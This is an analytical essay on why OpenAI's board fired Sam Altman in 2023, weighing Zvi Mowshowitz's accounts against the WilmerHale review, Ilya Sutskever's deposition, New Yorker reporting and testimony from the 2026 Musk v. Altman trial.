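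Mowshowitz thought the paper was trivial and suspected that Altman had manufactured the quarrel. He reasoned that with Toner gone, Altman could have filled the board with allies. In his view, the directors' only real power was to hire or fire the chief executive, and they had to use it while Sutskever was on their side or Altman would take over.

Readers raised several objections:

- One thought that the argument leaned too heavily on The New York Times. The newspaper had implied that the quarrel set off the firing without ever stating it, and Mowshowitz had built his account on the implication.
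- Another praised him for usually separating what he observed from what he inferred, but made an exception for the claim that Altman started it. Nobody outside knew who had, and the people involved might not have known either.
- Others asked why the directors couldn't have added sympathetic members to the board instead. A reply was that Altman would have treated this as a vote of no confidence and fought back.
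- A further objection was about votes. Removing a director took four of the six, and even with Sutskever's support Altman and Brockman had only three.

The New Yorker's later reporting suggests an answer to the last point. Altman had approached directors one by one about replacing Toner. When they compared what he had told them, some felt that he had misrepresented them to each other as supporting her removal. If so, he was looking for the vote he lacked, or hoping to make her position untenable without it. A person familiar with Altman's view said that he admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to get a board member removed, but denied trying to manipulate the others. So Mowshowitz was right that Altman had tried to remove her.

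Sutskever's testimony in October 2025 also confirms this part of the account. He said he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had "at least at one point" supported it. He also thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Sutskever later voted with Toner against Altman, so loyalty to Altman can't explain his objection to the paper. Readers had disagreed on the same question. Some said no board would tolerate public criticism from one of its own members, while others said a charity's directors should be free to make it. Altman may have used the paper as an opportunity, but he had some grounds for complaint.

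The claim that Altman started the fight looks weaker because Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until enough directors had left that the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman. He had begun considering it well before Toner's paper came out. Oddly, he then supported removing Toner from the board, which would have lost him a vote he needed, and the deposition doesn't explain why. The quarrel over the paper may still account for why the board acted in November, but by then at least one director had wanted Altman gone for a long time.

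## What later documents and sworn testimony showed about the firing

The four directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting what he told them. OpenAI's announcement gave that reason, and most of the later evidence supports it. That evidence also shows that many of the examples behind the accusation came from Murati, who gave them to Sutskever, who passed them to the independent directors.

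### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the firing. Its lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

The lawyers concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' reasons. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

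The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" was less of an acquittal than it sounds. A chief executive's conduct can justify firing him without requiring it. The finding meant that the old board had been entitled to fire Altman and the new one was free to keep him, but it left open whether he had misled anyone. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, and OpenAI did not publish a full report.

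Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). Toner and McCauley were less satisfied, and said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024).

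The review had access to far more evidence than any journalist, but its clients had a strong interest in moving on from the firing. OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board along with the findings. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quoted and discussed Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. According to his summary of the article, the review concentrated on possible crimes and looked for a way to clear Altman. Altman told the reporters he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

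Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake", which seems too strong. A pure whitewash would probably not have confirmed that the old board had given its real reasons, or that it had the right to act on them. But without a report, outsiders can't tell which accusations the lawyers tested or what they concluded about each one.

### What the directors had heard

In her first long public account, in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and said the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, later testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication with them (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Her testimony supports Toner on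 this point, though Zilis is not a neutral witness because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

The new board answered accusations like Toner's by saying that WilmerHale had already examined them. The lawyers had looked at the management and governance issues that the old board knew about and others they found themselves. After receiving those findings, the new directors expressed full confidence in Altman.

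Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a fuller list of accusations in March 2025. Mowshowitz went through it in *OpenAI #12*, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives some of the same examples:

- Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
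- He didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to The New Yorker, McCauley heard about it from an employee who pulled her aside after a meeting.
- He didn't tell them that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.
- He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board because of her paper. McCauley had said no such thing.

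The last accusation is the most serious for a board, because directors can't make decisions together if the chief executive misreports what they say to each other. Mowshowitz thought it alone required Altman's removal.

### The Sutskever memo

The directors also had a 52-page memo from Sutskever setting out a case against Altman. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a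 memo criticising Brockman.

Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. For instance, the memo said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people whose experiences he described, because "it didn't occur to me". The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether the directors had interviewed them. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of one episode, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

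These admissions weaken the memo as proof of what Altman did. They matter less to why the board acted, since the directors evidently believed the memo. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to the directors with his concerns. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause".

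Sutskever had a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. Republic World reported that he told the court in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he had grievances too. Hagey reported that Altman had promised him and Jakub Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research, and Sutskever's memo counted this among Altman's lies. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces part of an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote two days after the firing. Scott thought Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues. He was giving Microsoft's "best understanding" while the company was helping Altman to return, so his email is weak evidence about the other three directors, but it does suggest that Sutskever's motives were partly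 personal.

Accounts differ on how long Sutskever spent gathering evidence against Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he did so for about a year. In the deposition, he said only that he had considered Altman's removal for at least that long. He said he collected the screenshots at the directors' request.

### Murati and the document of 16 November

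Murati had complained to Altman himself well before the firing. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field describes, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was creating chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the directors' own concerns.

In recorded testimony that the court played on 6 May 2026, Murati said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". But The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. These positions are compatible, since someone can want a manager to change without wanting him fired. The directors seem to have mistaken her complaints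 for a commitment to support them.

On 16 November, the four directors signed a document that terminated Altman and named Mira Murati as his replacement, which shows how much they were relying on her. The document fits the two-step route that OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed. It also supports WilmerHale's criticism of the process, because the directors put their decision in writing the day before they spoke to Altman.

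Toner harshly criticised what Murati did next, saying she had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". She also said Murati had shown no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. According to Hagey, the board stayed silent to protect Murati as a source. Murati was by then working to reverse the board's decision.

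Hagey also reported that the directors hadn't told even Murati why they had fired Altman. They must have told her by early Monday, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" he couldn't be chief executive. So when she put her name at the top of the employee letter hours later, she knew much more about the board's case than most of the people who signed after her.

### Honesty or safety?

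One episode in the Sutskever memo shows why the firing is hard to classify as being about either honesty or safety. The episode concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, had to go through the deployment safety board.

According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Murati checked Altman's claim that the lawyers had cleared the model to skip its review. She asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

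Sutskever's memo cited the episode as an example of Altman lying to Murati. But his screenshots came from her, he hadn't spoken to Kwon, the head lawyer, and he didn't know whether the model had been through the review, so the memo adds little independent support to her testimony. Hagey's report that Kwon denied saying what Altman attributed to him is more useful, though Altman could still have misunderstood him.

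Altman was accused of lying about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody showed that the model was dangerous, and by Murati's account the review took place. (Mowshowitz assumed in 2025 that OpenAI had skipped it, and thought skipping it would have been defensible.) The alleged lie mattered because the part-time directors couldn't test models themselves, so they relied on internal reviews and on accurate reports of what those reviews had found. The accusations about the GPT-4 enhancements and the test in India raise the same problem.

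WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety hadn't caused the firing, even though several of the complaints involved safety procedures. Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to safety, concluding that it "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to The New Yorker. Other complaints were unrelated to safety, including that Altman had offered the same job to two people and had given conflicting accounts of who would appear on a live stream. Murati called her own criticism "completely management related".

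### The approach to Anthropic

Eddy explored another possible motive at the deposition. She asked about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Eddy then asked about the merger proposal made during the weekend of the firing.

Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and that a call with the Amodeis followed. He remembered her as the most supportive director. According to Mowshowitz, Toner has said that Sutskever's version is untrue and that the talks had nothing to do with the rest of the events. Mowshowitz considers her highly credible but doesn't specify which details she disputes.

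Whichever of them is right, the merger is a poor explanation for the firing. By Sutskever's account, the proposal came after the board had fired Altman, and Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible, strongly opposed the merger. The directors' willingness to consider it is better evidence of how few options they had by then than of why they fired him.

### Altman's defence and the verdict

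Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with a former director's description of a "toxic culture of lying" and with seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy, DW reported. The phrase came from testimony on 7 May, when two former directors gave evidence, according to Swift (2026). Toner and McCauley testified at the trial about the decision to fire Altman. Altman said there had been "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal, and added, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

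Altman is denying here that he meant to deceive anyone, which leaves open whether some of what he told the directors was false. A misunderstanding could plausibly explain one or two of the accusations, but it is less convincing as an explanation for a long list from several colleagues. He has a better case on the process, because the directors never put their evidence to him before deciding, and their main document relied heavily on claims that its author hadn't checked. In a call after the firing, they pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he replied, "I can't change my personality." The remark could have been an admission or just exasperation, and Altman doesn't recall making it.

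Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman after the deposition became public. He wrote that people were willing to believe "tawdry, extreme stuff" about Altman, and that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam had recently criticised OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he did not defend the company automatically. But he vouched for Altman's character without answering the specific accusations.

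The trial didn't settle whether those accusations were true. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the conclusion that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). A verdict on the merits would have decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, as Musk claimed, and the jurors could have rejected those claims even if they believed all of Toner's testimony.

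### How Mowshowitz read the new evidence

Mowshowitz became more certain as the evidence came out. In *OpenAI #12*, he wrote that if Hagey's facts were right, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman. He argued that the directors either had a duty to fire Altman or were "outright lying about what happened".

WilmerHale's finding describes another possibility, in which the board was allowed to fire Altman but didn't have to. Sutskever's deposition, six months after Hagey's article, pointed to one more, in which the directors honestly believed accusations that nobody had checked properly. Mowshowitz also reported that the AI model Claude had agreed with him after reading Hagey's article. A reader replied, reasonably, that Claude would probably answer "yes" to a question like his whether or not the article supported it.

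The facts post had called Altman "very good at power games", but in 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that Altman had won because his opponents played badly. He pointed out that Altman had let three allies leave the board without replacing them. After the deposition, he blamed Murati and Sutskever as well as the directors for failing to explain themselves, and thought Murati could have become OpenAI's permanent chief executive if they had been open from the start. In April 2026, he found the New Yorker investigation mostly fair and consistent with his earlier account.

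In his November 2025 post on the deposition, Mowshowitz wrote "As I said at the time" of his view that the attempt to fire Altman was mostly not a fight over safety and was about "ordinary business issues". But he did not write in the facts post that the firing was mostly about something other than safety. He said there that the conflict was not purely about fear of AI, and he quoted Shear's denial. The only board objections he introduced with "We do know" were that Altman was "moving too quickly", cared too little about safety and was too interested in products and other companies.

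The follow-up post is closer to what Mowshowitz remembered. It described a struggle for control of the board, which Altman had started by trying to remove Toner, and suggested that the directors had many small examples of dishonesty. But a fight over who controls a company building AGI is hardly an "ordinary business issue", and safety was still part of his explanation. He thought Toner's remark about the company's destruction reflected a fear of what Altman would do with full control. His summary in *OpenAI #12* is more accurate than the one he gave in November, because it rejects safety as the board's motive but keeps it as part of Altman's reason for trying to remove directors.
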